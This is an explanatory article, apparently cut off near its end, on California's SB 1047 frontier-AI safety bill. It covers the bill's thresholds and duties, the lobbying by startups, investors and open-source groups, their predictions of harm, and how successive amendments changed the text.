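# California's SB 1047: the predicted harms to startups and open-source AI

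## What was SB 1047, and whom did it regulate?

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* that it would have been the first US law to make companies that build large models test them for safety. Venture capital firms, startup founders and advocates of open-source AI fought the bill, largely arguing that it would crush small developers.

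Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly, the lower house, passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley, he cited concerns about which models it covered. The votes and dates come from FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which also lists ten amended versions between March and August. Some reports from the time give other counts, such as Ghaffary (2024), written on the evening of the Assembly vote, which gives that vote as 41 to 9.

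### Training, compute and open weights

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text or other data through it, and software adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they take. One operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and "compute" is the general word for computing work. As of June 2024, the most advanced models had taken roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the figure in the bill, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

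People also use FLOPs for the speed of a computer, in operations per second, and confusing this with the total number of operations leads to mistakes. On a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the interviewer claimed that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. A machine of that class performs roughly a billion operations a second, so it would need about three billion years to reach 10^26 operations.

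Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to adapt it to a task or change its behavior. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training. The Assembly committee illustrated the difference by comparing the amounts of data involved. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens.

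Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model without asking. This is open-weight release, which most people in 2024 called open source. Independent experts can examine such a model, but anyone can also alter it, including people with bad intentions, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

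### Which models, and which developers

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to what it called covered models. Earlier drafts differed, in places substantially. A newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The cost excluded salaries and data purchases and was based on the developer's reasonable estimate.

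Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute threshold every year. It could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature passed a new law. So even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold, the bill would not have covered a new model that cost less than that amount to train.

Fine-tuning an existing covered model also created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute cost more than $10 million. The bill defined a "developer" as a person who did either the original training or fine-tuning on this scale.

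Coverage did not depend on a company's revenue, headcount or age. The bill defined "person" to include individuals, firms and any other nongovernmental organization or group acting together, so a nonprofit that spent enough on a single training run would have had the same duties as Google. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, points out that philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers train models too. A company did not count as a developer if it only bought access to a covered model, built an application on one, or fine-tuned one for less than $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, published by the bill's supporters, stresses that such companies had no obligations under the bill.

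Some of the original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which were copies of a covered model that did not qualify as new covered models. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning. The definition is oddly drafted for fine-tuned copies. Read literally, it included them only if the tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy tuned for $50,000 would then fall outside the definition, unless it fit one of the other categories. The supporters' summary treats any modified version as a derivative. On both readings, the person doing the cheap tuning had no duties under the bill, but it is unclear how far the original developer was responsible for the result.

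### Critical harm

The precautions had one object, which was to prevent "critical harm". The bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
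- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had contributed nothing material, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The bill did not target deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination. Wiener told Goldman that "you can't do everything in one bill" and that other bills then before the legislature dealt with those issues.

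### What a developer had to do

A developer's duties began before training, when it had to put in place cybersecurity that matched the risks, including theft by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and all copies of the model and its derivatives under the developer's control. Opponents called this a kill switch. The developer did not control copies that other people had downloaded, so the requirement did not cover them, according to the supporters' summary.

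Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, which was a central part of the bill. The protocol had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and how it would test for that risk. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for others modifying the model later, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them, and senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

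The developer had a second set of duties to meet before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, even inside the company. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation.

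The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026, and to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Each year they had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the first due within 30 days of a model's release. They had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents counted if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting without a user's request.

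Under the bill, developers assessed their own models and could release them without an agency's approval. The attorney general could bring a civil suit against a developer that broke the rules.

The bill also required operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and to ask whether the customer meant to train one. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The bill protected employees of developers and of their contractors who reported violations or dangerous models to the state, even if the danger involved no violation of the law. It also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, to approve the agency's regulations.

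Finally, the bill called for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that was to give researchers and startups access to computing power. The bill covered only the design, and even that part would take effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget.

### The case for the bill

The three sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI. In California's legislature, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and usually help draft it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field, also supported the bill, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

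Supporters conceded that no existing model could cause the critical harms listed in the bill. But they wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a question-and-answer page for the public, that models might be able to in the next couple of years, so developers should start taking narrow precautions now. The Assembly committee quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, as saying that a legislature that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally do the job, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, but he doubted that it would. He pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Washington.

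Supporters also argued that the bill required little that was new. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported Wiener's point that the leading laboratories had already promised safety measures in voluntary commitments to the White House. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and that a statute would outlast an order, which a later president could rescind. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The argument that the bill would add little cost holds only for companies that had made the promises and were keeping them. Even for those companies, a duty that an attorney general can enforce in court is stricter than a promise they interpret for themselves. Still, the existing promises and testing make it hard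 to believe that anyone able to spend $100 million on a training run could not afford safety testing.

### Three meanings of "startup"

Both sides claimed to be looking after startups, but the companies they had in mind were often quite different ones.

People usually use "startup" to mean a small new company. News coverage described startups this way when more than 140 founders of AI companies signed a letter from Y Combinator, the San Francisco startup incubator. One report, which Geek News Central (2024) reproduced, mentioned the "many fledgling companies" that the incubator supports, about half of them working on AI. The open letter from a16z also warned of a chilling effect on "small business entrepreneurship".

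Investors use the word "startup" more broadly, for any company funded by venture capital, whatever its size. The venture capital trade association, NVCA (2024), told legislators that over 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020, a count based on funding rather than size. An economic study for the opposition by Encina Advisors (2024) used a *Forbes* list of top AI startups and reported that the 32 Californian companies on it held 91.1% of global AI funding. Those companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, were not small businesses as a group.

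"Startup" can also mean a company that builds its product on a model someone else trained. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for a network of thousands of startups, wrote to Wiener on behalf of companies that use and deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Such a company might rent access to a large model or fine-tune an open-weight one for a few thousand dollars. The bill gave it no duties, so the bill could have harmed it only indirectly, through the developer whose model it depended on.

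## Who spoke for startups and open source, and what did they predict?

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), published on 7 June, reported that startup founders and their investors had become vocal only over the previous month. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on and went public because its changes did not satisfy them. Wiener responded to the pressure by holding a town hall, meeting with founders and promising further amendments.

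Trade groups had already made some of the arguments that startups would later use. In April, Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, objected that the bill gave special treatment to the largest existing models and to models built on them. It expected this to reduce the number of new competitors and strengthen the biggest developers.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and numerous startups, defended open models in May in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The draft at the time required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and all its derivatives, which a developer cannot do once other people have downloaded the weights. The draft exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but the developer had to establish before training that the model would qualify, counting any capability that experts could later bring out by fine-tuning.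 The Alliance thought that few models, if any, could qualify. It conceded that no openly available model had yet reached 10^26 operations, but it expected open models to get there, and wrote that the bill seemed intended to freeze them "at the 2024 level". It asked for a workable exemption, duties limited to what a developer controls, and specific exceptions for open source.

### The investors' campaign

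On 19 June, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. Midha (2024) predicted that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon bring many more models under the bill than those of the technology giants. He did not think the $100 million threshold would help, because nobody had settled whether training costs included things like researchers' salaries or earlier training runs. He argued that large companies had the lawyers and lobbyists to shape the answer in their favor, while small teams did not. He called this "blatant regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

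Midha expected most startups to move to friendlier states or countries, and open-source AI research in the United States to be "completely crushed". He said no rational founder would risk jail or financial ruin to advance the technology, and compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law targeting people who misuse models instead. He urged listeners to call their Assembly representative and post about the bill online. The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to legislators. According to Transformer, the firm claimed on the site that the bill would let China take the lead in AI.

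Y Combinator's letter followed on 21 June, addressed to the chairs of the two Assembly committees about to consider the bill. It was the incubator's first public statement on the matter. Luther Lowe, its head of public policy, said that the letter had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours and spoke for "Little Tech", according to the report that Geek News Central reproduced. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists the founders' main objections:

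- the bill made developers answer for other people's misuse of their models;
- a fixed compute threshold would soon be arbitrary, and companies outside California would escape it;
- the shutdown requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development";
- judges could interpret the vague wording however they liked.

The most widely repeated claim was that developers could go to prison. The bill would have required them to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with it. The founders wrote that developers could therefore "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). They wanted the people who abuse the tools to be held responsible.

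Wiener (2024) replied to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He was polite about the firms but called the claim about jail "categorically false" and "a scare tactic", saying that perjury required a deliberate lie. He also said that startups were not covered, that anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer under existing law, that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, and that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. He complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, though Y Combinator had been among the first groups he approached in 2023. After this, much of the dispute was about what the bill's text said.

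### The summer's articles and letters

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, defended open source in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, focusing on the uncertainty developers would face. Leading researchers disagreed about what harms a model might cause, he wrote, so developers could hardly certify the answer under penalty of perjury. He imagined a developer who takes honest precautions today and faces an aggressive prosecutor years later, when a jury may disagree about what was reasonable. Ng also worried about the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator that could change the threshold for fine-tuned models and charge developers fees. Even small teams might then need an auditor, and many open-source contributors had no revenue to pay for one.

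On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a fourteen-page rebuttal. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) asserted that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, the firm expected the number of covered models to at least triple within the year. It also predicted that startups would have to hire outside lawyers for work that large companies could do in-house. It warned that businesses built on someone else's model might suddenly lose access to it if the attorney general obtained a shutdown order, and that hackers might exploit the shutdown mechanism.

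In the same letter, Ramaswamy also made arguments that had little to do with startups. He wrote that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce out of proportion to any benefit to California, and that existing law already prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks. He cited Apple and Meta, which had recently held back AI products from the European Union, as evidence that companies withhold products from strict jurisdictions.

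Three more attacks on the bill appeared on 6 August, the most restrained of them from Engine, the startup lobby. Engine acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill and praised the plan for a public computing cluster, though it wanted that plan in a separate bill. It mainly argued that the bill would hurt startups indirectly. Even if the law covered only a handful of companies, attaching heavy penalties to a safety judgment made before training would discourage others from building models. Startups would then have fewer models to choose from and fewer open ones to adapt. Engine also pointed out that regulators could later move the thresholds in either direction.

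NVCA, the venture capital association, stressed the risk that startups would relocate. It argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small teams, and that California relies so heavily on capital gains taxes that even a slight migration of AI startups would hurt the state's budget. It also warned of possible imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities. Much of its letter matches *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, an undated letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The two letters make the same budget argument and share a sentence near the start about the bill's "severe unintended consequences", so they should not count as two independent assessments.

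The R Street coalition also argued that the state would have a reason to inspect the finances of companies that claimed to be under the threshold, which would burden firms the bill did not cover. It added that because computing costs fall quickly, a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and face no regulation. The coalition accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

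The third piece that day reached a much wider audience. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the…* that the bill would most hurt "little tech", universities and the public sector, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody could switch off, and that students would lose access to the open-weight models they study. She granted that academic models were below the bill's threshold, but said the bill would cover them if public investment in them grew as she hoped.

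Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener the next day, arguing that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support the bill's legal duties (Lofgren, 2024). Small companies had advanced models because bigger companies released them, she wrote, and the "natural response" to liability for other people's misuse would be to stop releasing them. She also saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. She supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. The House Science Committee Democrats also published a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, warning that the bill could cement the dominance of large companies. On 11 August, Wiener disputed several of Lofgren's claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

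Li's article and Lofgren's intervention gave the campaign allies that investors could not have provided themselves. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto later that month, and Representative Nancy Pelosi also came out against the bill. Opposition continued after the final amendments. A coalition acknowledged in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) that supporters had adopted changes in good faith, but still objected that the bill regulated model development. AI Alliance members said their concerns from May remained, and NVCA (2024) sent its own veto request on 12 September.

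### The predictions

The documents overlap heavily, and their forecasts come down to five:

1. Startups would be covered, at once or as computing became cheaper. Midha, Andreessen Horowitz, Engine and Ng all said so in some form.
2. Founders and developers could go to jail, or face ruinous lawsuits, over what other people did with their models. Y Combinator's founders, Midha and Ng made the most of this.
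3. Companies would stop releasing the weights of their most capable models. The AI Alliance, Li, Lofgren and the R Street coalition predicted it, along with Y Combinator.
4. AI companies would leave California, start elsewhere or withhold products from the state. Both investment firms, NVCA and Lofgren warned of this.
5. Large companies would gain, because they could afford compliance and their smaller rivals could not. Chamber of Progress, Midha and Andreessen Horowitz made this claim.

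Those listed here also use "startup" to mean different things. Andreessen Horowitz was writing about companies that could pay for very large training runs, and Engine mostly about companies that never could, so a prediction can be right for one kind of company but not the other.

### What the parties stood to gain or lose

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. If those companies spent the money that way, some of them might have had duties under the bill. The signatories of Y Combinator's letter, by contrast, included companies in healthcare and finance, which probably needed good models to build on more than they needed freedom to train very large ones.

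Both firms also owned stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer pointed out when it questioned their claim to speak for small companies. A law that burdened OpenAI would have cost both firms money. If the law had instead protected OpenAI from new competitors, as a16z argued, they would have gained on OpenAI and lost on the competitors in their portfolios.

Meta had the clearest commercial reason to care about open weights. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly kept their software private, while Meta gave its Llama models away and could not control what people did with them. By the time of the AI Alliance statement, people had uploaded over 600 derivatives of Llama 3 to Hugging Face. Other Alliance members, such as Databricks, sold services for adapting open models. Startups that could not afford to train their own models needed Meta to keep publishing its models.

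The Stanford institute that Li co-directed received funding from technology companies including Google and IBM, according to Bloomberg Law. Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the veto that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Lovely wrote in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that a16z was among World Labs' backers and that neither Li's article nor the congressional statements citing her mentioned the company. Disclosing the company would have served readers better. But her connection to it has no bearing on whether open models would have survived the bill, and her concern for students and academic research was consistent with her job.

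The supporters had interests and allegiances too. Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and his Center for AI Safety took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. Goldman reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of the bill's backers as "EA just doing EA things". Supporters often cited a poll that the Center for AI Safety had commissioned, in which 77% of likely voters favored the bill. Wiener had political ambitions. He wanted Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter for it.

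Supporters wanted minimum legal requirements for the most powerful models. On 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it required no license. Yoshua Bengio also wrote in Fortune (2024), nine days after Li's article, that the bill would encourage research on AI safety. Other academics argued in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that as long as precautions were voluntary, companies that took them were at a disadvantage against those that rushed their models out.

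Investors who would bear a law's costs may understand them better than anyone else, and people who spend their careers working on a danger may understand it too. Both groups have a stake in the debate, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't show whether the claims are true.

### Divisions on every side

The large companies did not support the bill, although the fifth prediction might suggest they would. By the summer, Google opposed it unless amended, Meta had stated concerns and IBM opposed it outright, according to an Assembly committee analysis that Transformer cites. In a letter quoted by The Markup (2024), Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI announced its opposition in late August, arguing that companies would leave and that Congress should make the rules.

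Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was premature. After the August amendments, which met some of the company's requests, he told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Brice reported that the company remained wary of overly broad enforcement. In September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed the bill, including some whose own company was trying to stop it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

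Open-source developers as a group were less hostile to the bill than the campaign in their name suggested. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they shared his goals and welcomed the public computing cluster. EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. They still had serious objections, and offered to help make the structural changes they thought the bill needed. They argued that developers of open models are in a similar position to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They asked for a clearer legal standard, a broader definition of open source and firm rules for updating the thresholds, which they expected startups and universities to exceed before long. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face had told Goldman in July that the bill's aim of making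 developers more accountable fitted positions the company had taken before.

Startups also disagreed with one another. Daniel Jeffries, who ran a company called Kentaurus AI, said he had read every version of the bill and found its essence unchanged. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, supported it, and the bill's sponsors also counted the AI startups Imbue and Magic as supporters. Notion wrote in its letter of support that businesses that build on other firms' models cannot make those models safe themselves, so they benefit when the law gives that job to the original developer. It added that a catastrophe caused by one AI product would damage trust in everyone else's.

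These letters don't show what most startups thought. The number of signatures on Y Combinator's letter was only about 3% of NVCA's count of Californian AI startups. The letter was put together in two days and could not have reached everyone, so the missing signatures don't indicate support for the bill.

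## How did the amendments change the bill?

The California legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, and many of the best-known attacks on it came before the last big round of changes in mid-August. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter in June, for example, objected to a draft that differed in important ways from the one Newsom vetoed. A fair test of a prediction therefore compares it with the draft current at the time, and then with the final text. Critics who were right about a draft in May deserve credit even if an amendment later fixed the problem, but not for repeating the same point in September after the fix.

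### The spring drafts

The early drafts set no minimum training cost for a model to be covered. The 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on standard benchmark tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

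Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. Under the performance test, the bill would still have covered a model that met the 2024 standard several years later, even if a small company could by then afford to train it, so anyone who predicted in April that the bill would eventually reach startups was reading it correctly.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after outside experts had fine-tuned it to bring the capability out. A hazardous capability was one that made it much easier to cause the kinds of harm that later drafts called critical. The developer had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury, which exempted it from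 most of the other duties. Without the determination, it had to write a safety and security protocol, follow official guidance and be able to shut the model down. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

The draft made some allowance for the difficulty of ruling out capabilities in a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer that made a good-faith mistake still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. Developers could also use a shortcut if their model was weaker than an uncovered model with no apparent hazards, or weaker than a model that already had a determination. The comparison with uncovered models did little for the developer of a cheap model that was covered because of the performance test, since uncovered models were almost by definition weaker. That developer would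 have needed another company to certify a stronger model first.

By mid-May the determination had become optional and been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The AI Alliance attacked this version. Two other features of the spring drafts worried open-source developers. The original developer's duties extended to every modified copy of its model, no matter how much further training someone else had given it. The definition of full shutdown covered copies on any computer in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person.

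### June: a cost floor and limits on responsibility

The Assembly's first amended version, dated 5 June, replaced the performance test with a cost test. A new model was now covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted both conditions from the July text, and the final bill kept them.

The June version also narrowed the original developer's responsibilities. If someone fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the compute used to train it, the result no longer counted as a derivative of the original. Among derivatives, developers now had to report safety incidents only for those they possessed or controlled. The definition of full shutdown now covered copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It excluded models used under a license that the owner neither granted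 at its discretion nor negotiated separately, such as an ordinary open-source license.

The June amendments changed the meaning of "hazardous", though this drew less notice. Under earlier drafts, the test was how much harder it would be to cause a catastrophe without any covered model, so a developer might have been held responsible for an ability that older, exempt models already gave everyone. The June text compared the new model with a world in which people had those exempt models. It also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

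Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the limited duty exemption, so every covered model carried the full set of duties. It also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning a model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, and the fine-tuner became its developer. For very large models, this shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner sooner. If the original had been trained on 4 × 10^26 operations, the shift would have come at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning instead of 10^26. The change helped companies that released their weights, but it exposed anyone doing heavy fine-tuning to a developer's duties.

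The fixed figure had no minimum cost. From 2027, the proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed both that figure and the compute threshold for new models. The committee's summary of the new shutdown duty applies the limit "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The final text applied it to both. Unmodified copies already counted as derivatives, so the omission probably made little difference.

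The table compares the main drafts. The third column combines the June committee's text with the July version that critics were reading in early August.

| | 8 April | 5 June | Late June and July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New models covered** | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | Same, but regulator could change the compute figure from 2027 | Same |
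| **Fine-tuned models** | All derivatives fall to the original developer | Separate model above 25% of original compute | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, but only if compute also cost over $10 million |
| **Way out of the main duties** | Positive safety determination before training | Limited duty exemption | None | None |
| **Full shutdown** | Copies held by "a person" | Copies held by original developer or cluster operator, with an exception for standard licenses | Derivatives only if developer controls them | Model and derivatives only if developer controls them |
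| **Standard of precaution** | Reasonable assurance; determination must "exclude the possibility" of hazard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| **Perjury clause** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Regulator** | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
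| **Civil penalties** | Possible without harm | Possible without harm | Possible without harm | Only after harm or imminent risk |
| **Uniform prices** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Details of specific tests** | Before training | Before training | Before training | Before release |

### The August amendments

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with changes that the Los Angeles Times (2024) said were meant to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, describes them one by one. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present the changes favorably. The final text matches his account of the thresholds, the regulator and the standard of care.

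For people who adapt other companies' models, the most important addition was a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost, and the July text did lack a dollar minimum. The floor probably made no immediate difference. By a rough estimate from early 2024, 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $110 million, depending on the chips, so fine-tuning at the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $21 million to $33 million, already well above the floor. The floor mainly protected against falling prices and against a regulator that might lower the compute threshold, since no agency could change the dollar figure. Calvin also notes that only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. This matters because someone who downloads an open model often can't tell how much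 compute earlier users have put into it.

The amendments removed the perjury clause. Official digests of earlier drafts included a statement that the bill would expand the crime of perjury, which the final bill's digest omits. Existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied to the annual statement of compliance.

The amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. Andrew Ng had worried about the fees it would charge developers, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that nothing limited its power to change the thresholds. Most of that power passed to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, which would also issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. Those rules would be binding, whereas the Division could only have given advice on auditing. Small developers would no longer have faced a new regulator, but they would still have had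 to watch for changes a state agency made to the compute thresholds.

The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a sensible person would have done in the same position. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol and how well the developer had investigated the risks. Lawyers and judges already knew the term, which helped developers without large legal departments. A related change made clear that the bill covered only harm that the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled. Calvin gives the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one just as easily from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible for the resulting harm.

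Earlier drafts let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, even if nobody had been harmed. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described these penalties in its analysis of the March text. That text required harm or an imminent threat only for other remedies, such as an order to stop. The August version required harm or an imminent threat for the penalties instead. Court orders would now follow ordinary California law. Calvin writes that under this law, a judge can grant an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. The August version also no longer listed full shutdown and deletion as remedies, though it did not forbid courts from ordering them.

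Wiener removed an older provision on uniform pricing, which had little to do with catastrophes. It would have required developers and cloud companies to publish one price list for everyone, with discounts allowed for public bodies, universities and noncommercial research. This might have helped startups, since suppliers could not have charged them more than large customers. But the provision did not allow discounts for commercial startups, so it might also have stopped cloud companies from offering them cheap computing. Calvin says startups and larger companies both objected to it.

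Finally, developers no longer had to specify all their tests before training. They still needed a testing procedure at that stage, but could record the specific tests and results later, as long as they did so before release. This suited the way developers work, since they may not think of a useful test for the finished model until after training has begun.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, instead of sending them only to the state. Annual audits would begin in 2026, two years earlier than the committee had proposed in June. The exception for publicly available information now applied only to information an ordinary person could find, so it would not cover a model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers.

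### Who asked for what

Several groups sought some of these changes. The AI Alliance asked in May for duties limited to what a developer controls, and the June amendments largely granted that. Y Combinator's founders complained the loudest about perjury. But the August changes most closely followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the Appropriations Committee on 23 July under the heading "Support if Amended".

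Anthropic said that it did not support the bill as it stood. It agreed that developers should have safety protocols, and had already applied its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state set standards for a protocol and sue over them before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's leaders had worked on their policy for months, and still found many ambiguities in it during the first launch. The company argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models might easily require the wrong precautions. It also thought that many people reasonably feared the Frontier Model Division could harm startups and independent developers.

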